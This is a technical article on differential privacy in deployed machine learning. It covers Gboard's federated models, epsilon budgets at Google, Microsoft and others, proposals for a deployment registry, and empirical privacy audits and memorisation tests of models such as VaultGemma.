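Matrix factorisation generalises the tree. Let X hold the combined update from each round, and let A be the matrix that turns updates into running totals. The method writes A as a product BC, adds independent noise Z to CX, and multiplies by B:

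B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z)

This adds the correlated noise C⁻¹Z to the updates. If C is the identity matrix, the noise is independent across rounds, as in DP-SGD. The tree corresponds to another fixed C, and an optimiser can search for a better one.

A two-round example shows the gain. Suppose C has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 below it. Round 1 gets noise z₁ and round 2 gets z₂ − 0.5z₁, so half of the first round's noise cancels in the final total. A phone in round 1 now affects both rows of CX, so the noise has to be about 1.12 times as large. Even so, the final total has 1.25 units of noise, compared with 1.41 for independent noise.

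McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* that replacing tree aggregation with matrix factorisation lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for one production model, with every other setting unchanged. However, matrix factorisation requires the server to store a model-sized noise vector for each of hundreds of past rounds, and engineers must estimate the length of the run in advance. Their own variant, BLT, compresses the past noise into about four model-sized buffers and performs nearly as well.

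All these methods need a limit on how often a phone contributes. A timer on each phone makes it wait, usually one to six days, before it can take part again. The privacy accounting uses the largest number of times any phone could have contributed and the smallest gap between its contributions. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the gap can't exceed 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds could use each phone about 20 times. A language with few speakers has fewer phones, which shortens the gap and weakens the guarantee.

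### From one Spanish model to every Gboard language

In 2022, Google announced its first privacy guarantee for a production network trained directly on user data, the model that suggests the next word to Spanish speakers in Spain. The guarantee was ρ = 0.81, or ε = 8.9. Google later lowered this figure twice without making the model worse.

| Year | Main change | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
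| 2022 | First model, with tree-based noise | 0.81 | 8.9 |
| 2023 | Phones wait six days between contributions instead of one | 0.35 | 5.37 |
| 2024 | Matrix factorisation replaces the tree | 0.15 | 3.42 |

By 2023 Google had launched more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2 (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Each is a single-layer recurrent network with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. Google pretrained them on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one test, and then typically trained them on 6,500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 7.

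In live tests in five European countries, people picked the suggested word 3% to 8% more often than with the older models based on word counts. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, where the previous models were non-private neural networks, the rate rose or fell by less than 0.4%, so a moderate privacy guarantee caused almost no measurable loss in performance, at least for this task.

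The privacy guarantee was much stronger (ρ was lower) with more phones. The model for Portugal, with an estimated 0.83 million phones, had ρ = 1.86 after 530 rounds, while the model for Brazil, with 16.6 million, had ρ = 0.45 after 3,600 rounds.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, February 2024) reports more than 30 Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The two at 0.994 were next-word models for Portuguese in Brazil and for Spanish in a group of Latin American countries. The Brazilian model trained for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with over 12,000 phones in each round and at most two contributions from each phone.

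Google then launched eight models that re-rank candidate words as people type. The Brazilian model has ε = 1.23, while the one for Mexican Spanish has ε = 11.58, above the limit of 10 that Google researchers call reasonable. By May 2025, according to McMahan and colleagues, Google had replaced every federated Gboard language model that lacked a differential privacy guarantee.

A test of the Brazilian re-ranking model shows that the number of phones limits how low ε can go. With about 6,500 phones per round, no phone had to contribute more than once in 2,000 rounds, and ε was 1.25. Nearly doubling both the phones per round and the noise left accuracy about the same, but some phones then had to contribute twice, so ε fell only to 0.98.

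### Secure hardware

The newest figures come from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload their encrypted training text once, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are processors that keep data hidden from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running. Google's previous production model for English had ρ = 0.641, and the new one has ρ = 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the exact Gaussian formula gives ε ≈ 7.5 for the previous model and ε ≈ 4.1 for the new one. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and how often people corrected words did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

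Most of the gain came from scheduling. Because all the uploads arrive before training starts, the program can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, a phone had contributed at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, it could have contributed eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

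Previously, users could not check whether Google's server added the noise it was supposed to add. In the new system, a phone encrypts its data, and only a published program running in secure hardware can get the key. Outsiders can read the program's code, and in the example that Daly and colleagues print, it enforces a maximum ρ of 0.58. Users still have to trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

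There is room to lower ε further. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy accounting doesn't include any benefit from random sampling. Hiding that choice would strengthen the guarantee without adding noise. Daly and colleagues also tried only one configuration per model, so others might give a lower ε.

### Larger models and other companies

Google has used the new system only for models of up to 10 million weights. Larger models would probably need GPUs inside the secure hardware. Training on phones has about the same limit, according to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025).

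Google therefore uses private data indirectly for Gboard's proofreading feature, which runs on a large language model. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how a public language model generates artificial typing data. Small models trained with differential privacy help identify the examples most like real typing, and the larger model trains with more weight on those examples. The large model never trains on users' text, and because it only processes the output of private training, it adds nothing to their privacy loss.

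Microsoft limits private machine learning to ε = 4 for any one user's data over six months. Khavkin and Toch trace how Microsoft applied this limit to the model that suggests replies in Office email and chat. Microsoft's researchers had tested values from 0.5 to 4 and used ε = 3 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ as their main setting. The product used ε = 4, the most the policy allows, and δ = 10⁻⁷. If the budget resets every six months, someone who contributes data for five years could reach a total of ε = 40 by simple addition.

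Microsoft also uses private training for its phone keyboard, SwiftKey. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that the company had used private training to update small recurrent networks for several languages, and compares those networks with newer transformer models.

### Deployed models at ε ≤ 1

The two Gboard next-word models at ε = 0.994 appear to be the only deployed models trained on user data with a stated ε ≤ 1 for a whole device. Gboard's next-word networks are very small by current standards, with 2.4 or 4.4 million weights and vocabularies of 10,000 to 20,000 words. VaultGemma, which Google released for research at ε ≤ 2 per text sequence, is more than 200 times larger.

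No deployed model appears to state ε = 0.5 for a whole user or device. By the Gaussian formula, going from ε = 0.994 to 0.5 at the same δ would take about 1.9 times as much noise. To keep the average update as accurate in Brazil, Google would need about 23,000 phones per round. If each phone still contributed at most twice in 2,000 rounds, that would take about 23 million phones instead of 12 million, and Google estimated that Brazil had 16.6 million. The same model could probably reach ε = 0.5 in a somewhat larger market, and random sampling inside the secure hardware might make up for the shortfall in Brazil.

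### Why a smaller epsilon can be the weaker guarantee

Facebook's movement maps have ε = 2 for one day of a user's data, while Microsoft's reply model has ε = 4 for six months, so Facebook's lower ε does not necessarily mean a stronger guarantee. The table shows the largest ε that each system allows for a secret spread over different lengths of time, with Facebook's daily values added up.

| What the person wants to hide | Facebook's maps | Microsoft's replies |
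|---|---|---|
| One day of activity | 2 | 4 |
| One month | 60 | 4 |
| Six months | 364 | 4 |

If Alice wants to hide that she left home on one particular Tuesday, Facebook's guarantee is stronger than a six-month guarantee at ε = 4. If she wants to hide that she stopped travelling to work in March and stayed at home until September, Facebook's guarantee gives her almost no formal protection, while the six-month guarantee would still limit what an attacker could learn. Simple addition gives a total ε of 364, which is an overestimate, but the standard conversion through ρ only lowers it to about 290 at δ = 10⁻⁷.

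A system with ε below 0.5 for a single query or word can have a much larger ε over a month or two. LinkedIn lets advertisers query how users engage with their content at ε = 0.15 per query, but the limit for one analyst's queries over a month is ε = 34.9. Google finds new words for Gboard's dictionaries at ε = 0.32 per word, but one person can contribute 60 words in 60 days, and by group privacy, ε for all 60 could reach about 19.

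The reported ε also depends on the choice of δ. Ted converts every guarantee stated in ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, so Gboard's best models appear in that list at ε = 0.69, while Google reports ε = 0.994 for the same models.

### How organisations chose their values

Khavkin and Toch compared 42 deployments, 32 of them commercial and 10 by governments or non-profits, with 81 academic papers. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic papers. Values in both groups of deployments have tended to rise over the past five years, although Gboard's have fallen.

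The gap between industry and academia is hard to interpret. Many academic papers release simple counts, which lose little accuracy at a small ε, and they typically test on small fixed datasets. Companies often collect data continuously, and some, like Apple, add the noise on users' own devices. Khavkin and Toch also converted repeated collections to a daily ε where they could, so the medians do not measure anyone's total privacy loss.

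The table shows the main reason each group gave for its parameters.

| Reason | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic papers (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 25% | 20% | 59% |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Common practice | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| Balancing privacy against usefulness | 28% | 0 | 4% |
| A fixed accuracy or privacy target | 16% | 40% | 6% |
| Policy, law or ethics | 13% | 30% | 0 |

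Few of these choices started from the risk to a person, as Pathiraja and Reiter's method does. Israel's health ministry, for example, aimed for a total ε below 10 because of earlier releases by others, and published its birth records at 9.98. Ted defends large budgets out of a concern, shared with Cyffers, that organisations would otherwise use improvised methods. If someone finds an attack on a differentially private system, its operators can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful again, whereas an improvised method may need a complete redesign.

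Disclosure was incomplete, so Khavkin and Toch often had to infer the privacy unit from a description, and their inferences can be wrong. They list Gboard's unit as one device per 24 hours, apparently because of its participation timer, but Google's guarantee covers everything a device contributed to the training run. Google has described the ε of one Android text-selection model only as "in the hundreds", without stating the unit.

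Published epsilon values can also be wrong. A project to share household electricity data from the company OhmConnect started from ε = 6.8, used a random 12.4% of the data, and multiplied 6.8 by 0.124 to report ε = 0.843. This approximation works only when ε is small. Ted applied the correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124(e^6.8 − 1)), and got 4.72. If the project's sampling was not uniformly random, the value is 6.8.

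### A public register

A shared record would make such errors and differences in units easier to spot. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed one, the "Epsilon Registry", in 2019 after finding no clear consensus among practitioners on how to choose ε. They hoped it would also make organisations compete on privacy.

The company Oblivious built a first prototype of a registry of differential privacy deployments in 2024. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) then designed a fuller version with 21 deployments. OpenDP, a Harvard-based project, used much of their work in the public site it announced in September 2025. Each entry records the privacy unit, the parameters and the method, along with the reasons for choosing them.

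Nanayakkara and colleagues tested their version with 16 practitioners, who rated deployments more highly when organisations had disclosed more. That gives companies some incentive to take part. The practitioners also worried that an entry could attract regulators' attention, and that popular but poor choices could become the standard. The second worry is reasonable, since 19% of the companies in the Tel Aviv survey had already justified their ε by common practice.

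A September draft report by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) proposed that NIST host the register and that the community contribute entries. The comment period closed on 5 December 2025. According to Howarth's February slides, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), the register is meant to encourage shared norms among companies and record how organisations use differential privacy. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have announced that its own version is open.

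## What attacks and audits show about larger epsilons

Most deployed private models have an ε between about 1 and 10. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee still allows a doubtful attacker to become almost certain, so the case for such values rests partly on evidence that real attacks fail. That evidence is good when attackers can only query a finished model, but much weaker when they have more access, and better attacks have already overturned some of it.

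### The limit on membership inference

In the standard test, membership inference, the attacker guesses whether a certain record was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of records in the data that the attacker correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly flags. For any attack on an (ε, δ)-private model,

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

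This is the definition of differential privacy, with S as the set of models that would lead the attacker to flag the record.

The false positive rate matters because an attacker who flags everybody finds every member but learns nothing. At ε = 0.5, an attacker who wrongly flags one in 1,000 non-members can find at most about 0.17% of members, compared with 0.1% from flagging people at random. At ε = 8, the same bound is about 300%, so it rules nothing out. A second bound, which swaps the roles of the two datasets, still applies, but it only limits the share of members found to 99.97%.

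Gaussian noise gives a tighter limit. With μ as the separation between the two bell curves described earlier, the best possible test achieves

true positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + μ)

The table shows the share of members an attacker could find at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column uses the μ values calculated earlier for full-batch training at δ = 10⁻⁸.

| ε | General bound | Gaussian noise |
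|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.33% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 4% |
| 10 | no useful limit | 7% |

The noise used in private training protects people at ε = 8 better than the general bound suggests. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, even the best attacker finds only 4% of members, though that is 40 times as many as chance would find.

### Why outsiders mostly fail

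Measured leakage has often been far below these limits. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 conjecture by Jayaraman and Evans that the analysis of DP-SGD overstates how much models leak in practice. Results at very large ε seemed to support the conjecture. In one case the Google guide relies on, private training at ε = 320 cut the extraction of training text about 15-fold, although e^320 has 139 digits. Extraction is harder than membership inference, so noise too weak to hide membership can still prevent extraction.

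*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared six attackers of increasing power. The weakest could only query the finished model, and flagged an image as a training image if the model's error on it was low. On CIFAR-10 at a stated ε of 4, it had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The researchers calculated from these rates that the real ε was at least 0.31.

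A figure like 0.31 is a lower bound on ε, though it is easy to misread as an estimate of the leakage. The ratio of the two rates is 8.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.1. But 0.2% of 1,000 trials is only two false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher. Once the calculation allows for that, the experiment shows only that ε was at least 0.31. A stronger attack could have shown more, but with 1,000 trials even an attacker who never made a mistake would have established only that ε was at least 5.6.

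Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, attribute part of the gap to what attackers don't know. The formal definition assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target's. The attacker in their paper knows only a pool of people, such as a hospital's patients, and that a random half of them are in the data. If the output shifts, this attacker can't tell whether the target or someone else in the pool caused it, so uncertainty about the other people acts as extra noise.

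They define a second parameter, the practical ε, which limits this less-informed attacker. The Bayes' rule limit given earlier also applies to it, so an attacker who starts at 50% can be right at most 99.9% of the time at ε = 7 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. For one method of choosing privately from a list of options, a formal ε of 7.5 can correspond to a practical ε of only 0.1. When they added Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records, a formal ε of at least 10 gave a practical ε below 0.9, so the attacker can be right at most about 71% of the time.

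These examples are small, and none involved training a neural network. Some simulations used only six records because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of people. The practical ε was close to zero when people's records resembled each other and rose as the data became more varied, because unusual records are easier to identify. The practical ε also rises if later releases reveal who else was in the data, while the formal one stays the same. Lowy and colleagues therefore do not recommend using the practical ε in place of the formal one.

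### Attackers with more access

The other attackers in *Adversary Instantiation* had powers that the formal definition allows. One planted an image designed to change the model as much as possible, which brought the measured ε to within roughly a factor of ten of the stated value. Letting the attacker also see every intermediate model raised the measured ε surprisingly little. The strongest attacker built the whole dataset and inserted its own gradients, and its measured ε matched the stated one. Proving a smaller ε for DP-SGD therefore requires an extra assumption, such as a limit on what the attacker can see.

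Few attackers can choose the whole dataset. With ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a stated ε of 8, the 2021 method measured an ε below 1, even for an attacker who saw every update and inserted gradients. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues measured about 7.1 in the same setting.

Nasr and colleagues' attacker inserts a canary, a planted gradient that makes leakage easy to detect. It has the maximum allowed length and points in a direction that ordinary examples hardly use. The attacker then measures how far each noisy update moved in that direction. The measurements centre on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it, in units of the clipping norm. Earlier audits treated the training procedure as a black box and had to observe extremely rare outcomes directly, which took thousands of training runs. Because the noise is known to be Gaussian, Nasr and colleagues could work out how likely the rare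 outcomes were from the common ones, and needed only two runs. For stated epsilons of 1, 4, 8 and 16, they measured 0.95, 3.73, 7.09 and 13.95. A more cautious statistical method gave 5.80 at a stated epsilon of 8.

This attacker is realistic in federated learning, where the server's operator sees updates and a participant can send a manipulated one. For one type of network, planting an image instead of a gradient was nearly as effective at stated epsilons below 10, as long as the attacker still saw every update.

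An attacker who sees only the finished model learns less, but better attacks have brought the measured ε closer to the stated one here too. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it, and measured an ε of about 1.6 at a stated 8. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) also chose the model's starting weights so that the planted record would stand out, which the privacy analysis permits. They measured 4.96 at a stated 10, and 6.95 when they trained on only 1,000 images. An attacker could do this in practice, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from weights that somebody else chose.

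All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10.

| Audit | Year | What the attacker could do | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 2021 | Query the finished model about a random image | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 2023 | Query the finished model about a planted image | 8 | 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 2024 | Query the finished model, having chosen its starting weights | 10 | 4.96 |
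| Nasr and colleagues | 2023 | See every update and insert gradients | 8 | 7.09 |

The query-only result of 1.6 came from a network with over 70% accuracy. The same attack found much less leakage in networks below 50%, and none in one trained on random pixels. A model that learns little from its data has little to leak, so low leakage in inaccurate private models may not carry over to more accurate ones.

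Audits also catch coding errors, which a privacy accountant cannot detect. Nasr and colleagues tested a deliberately faulty program that clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The claimed ε was 1.27, but they measured an ε above 35. Their method could also tell a true ε of 1.57 from the claimed 1.27. A developer who claims ε = 0.5 should run such a test, because a small mistake in the noise could easily double the real value.

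### Audits of fine-tuned language models

Membership inference is less reliable against language models, and its success depends heavily on the attacker's resources. Marek and colleagues' attack AUCs of 0.73 and 0.78 at ε = 8, reported earlier, came from an attacker who had fine-tuned a comparison model on similar private data. An attacker who only compared the fine-tuned model with its public pretrained version scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing, but scored 0.88 to 0.97 against models fine-tuned without privacy. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 therefore stopped an attacker without similar data but not one who had some, as another hospital or a former employee might.

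Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves people exposed in practice, and recommend values below 0.1. But their figures may overstate the leakage. An attack on one model they fine-tuned at ε = 8 reached an AUC of 0.98, while Gaussian noise at that ε should limit the AUC to about 0.83 to 0.88, depending on δ. The gap between the two attackers is more reliable than their exact scores.

The choice of canary matters as much as the attacker. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 on about 466,000 Enron emails. They planted canaries that a language model had generated at high temperature, which made them unusual enough to stand out but regular enough to learn. In their tests with differential privacy, these canaries leaked in cases where every other kind scored below μ = 1.35, the threshold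 under which they treat leakage as insignificant. But μ = 1.35 is roughly what ε = 8 allows at δ = 10⁻⁸, so leakage classed as insignificant can be close to the most that ε = 8 permits.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested text generated by models fine-tuned without privacy, which a company might release instead of the model. An older audit looked for pairs of words that the canaries and the generated text had in common. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second model on 100,000 generated emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the canaries than to similar texts that had not been planted. This detected far more leakage in the same emails, though still less than an attack on the fine-tuned model itself. They describe low measured leakage as necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

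### VaultGemma's memorisation tests

Two tests of VaultGemma, whose guarantee is ε ≤ 2 per sequence, gave opposite results because they used different text. For the technical report, *VaultGemma*, Google's team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with a difference of up to 10%. It never did, although every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The memorisation rate for such samples is therefore probably below about three in a million.

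Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, point out that most text in such a sample probably occurs only once, and language models rarely memorise text they have seen once. They instead used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. Each passage's opening has only one continuation in the Pile, and they left out repetitive passages. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens.

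| Model | Differentially private | Exact match | Match within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | no | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | no | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer passages exactly than the two non-private models closest to it. Some of its advantage over Gemma 2 may come from its smaller size, since larger models memorise more. With five attempts per passage, the share reproduced exactly rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of passages exactly when it had to produce 75 tokens instead of 50.

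Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not conflict with Google's guarantee. The guarantee covers each copy of a sequence separately, so by group privacy a passage with five copies in the training data has ε = 10 and δ ≈ 10⁻⁵, which leaves almost no formal protection. Diwan and colleagues could not see VaultGemma's training data, but it is much larger than the Pile, so many of these passages probably occur in it far more than five times. At ε = 0.5 per sequence, a passage would need twenty copies to reach ε = 10.

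Much of the reproduced text is probably harmless. One published example is a line of web code, including a long hash, that many sites copy. But a model could learn a private person's address in the same way, and removing or deduplicating such text before training is a more direct defence than a smaller ε.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone called Alice, and searched the web for the details it produced. Two completions matched real people, one of them a council employee. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because nobody outside Google can check whether those details were in the training data, and a model can generate a plausible email address from a council's web address. Diwan and colleagues also report no comparison with a non-private model.

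### Whether a large epsilon is worth having

Ted defends large values of ε by considering what an organisation would do instead. In the blog post's example, a hospital can train a useful model only at ε = 42. Better accounting might halve that without changing the model, and a closer analysis might then show a guarantee of ε = 2 for a single diagnosis. The hospital could also pay experts to attack the model. If ε still looks too large, the hospital will usually turn to a method such as k-anonymity, which makes each person look the same as at least k − 1 others, rather than keep its data to itself.

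Ted argues that improvised methods are strictly worse than differential privacy with a large ε, because they put no limit on privacy loss. They have also failed repeatedly in practice, while systems with a large ε have resisted attacks surprisingly well, although the evidence is limited and researchers don't fully understand why. Improvised methods are harder to repair too, because raising k from 20 to 30, for example, usually doesn't stop someone from exposing a person by subtracting one published table from another. An organisation that deploys differential privacy also learns how to do it, which may make a smaller ε possible next time.

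This is a convincing reason to prefer ε = 42 to k-anonymity, but a much weaker reason to prefer ε = 8 to ε = 2 when both would produce a usable model. Ted's suggestion to lower ε after someone finds an attack would protect only future releases. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, and an attack invented in five years will work on them.

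Ted concedes that a failed attack gives no lasting guarantee, and the history of audits supports this. At a stated ε of 8, the measured ε rose from below 1 to about 7 in two years because of a better test rather than a change in private training. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits now come within about 30% of the stated ε for a broad range of attackers, including some who see only the final model.

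Modi and colleagues also show that a developer can easily pass the existing audits. Their method removes training examples that look unusual to the privately trained model, as canaries usually do. They prove that this filter leaves the formal ε of DP-SGD unchanged. With the filter, a wide range of known audits measured an ε of about 0, with almost no loss of accuracy. Either the filtered models really leak less or the audits fail to detect what they leak, and Modi and colleagues say that only stronger audits can settle which. They argue that the measured ε can change as audits improve and should complement the formal guarantee. A company that reports a low measured ε next to a formal ε of 8 has shown that its model resists the attacks it tried.

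### When 0.5 protects people and 8 does not

The difference between ε = 8 and ε = 0.5 matters most when being in the data is a secret, as in a genetic study of people with one disease. Suppose a model is trained on data from 10,000 patients, and an attacker tests those patients along with a million other people, wrongly flagging 1,000 of the others. With Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the best attack could find about 400 of the patients, or 29% of the people it flagged. At ε = 0.5 it could find about 14, or 1.4% of the people it flagged, hardly more than the 1% of everyone tested who are patients.

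The choice of ε also matters when people contribute several records and the guarantee covers only one. If all four X-rays of one patient push the model in the same direction, μ is four times as large. At the same false positive rate, the best attack could find such patients almost 99% of the time at ε = 8 per image, but only 0.4% of the time at ε = 0.5. These are limits for an attacker with every advantage that the definition allows, and a real attacker would do worse. But at ε = 8 these patients are safe only if the attacker lacks information, whereas the limit at ε = 0.5 holds whatever the attacker knows.

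A smaller ε adds much less protection when each person has one record, outsiders can only query the model and the main worry is that it will repeat private text, because measured leakage at ε = 8 is already low. The developer can help keep it low by computing all the gradients itself and never publishing intermediate models, as Modi and colleagues suggest, and by removing duplicate records before training. These protections fail if someone steals the weights or the developer later publishes them, whereas a guarantee of ε = 0.5 would still hold.
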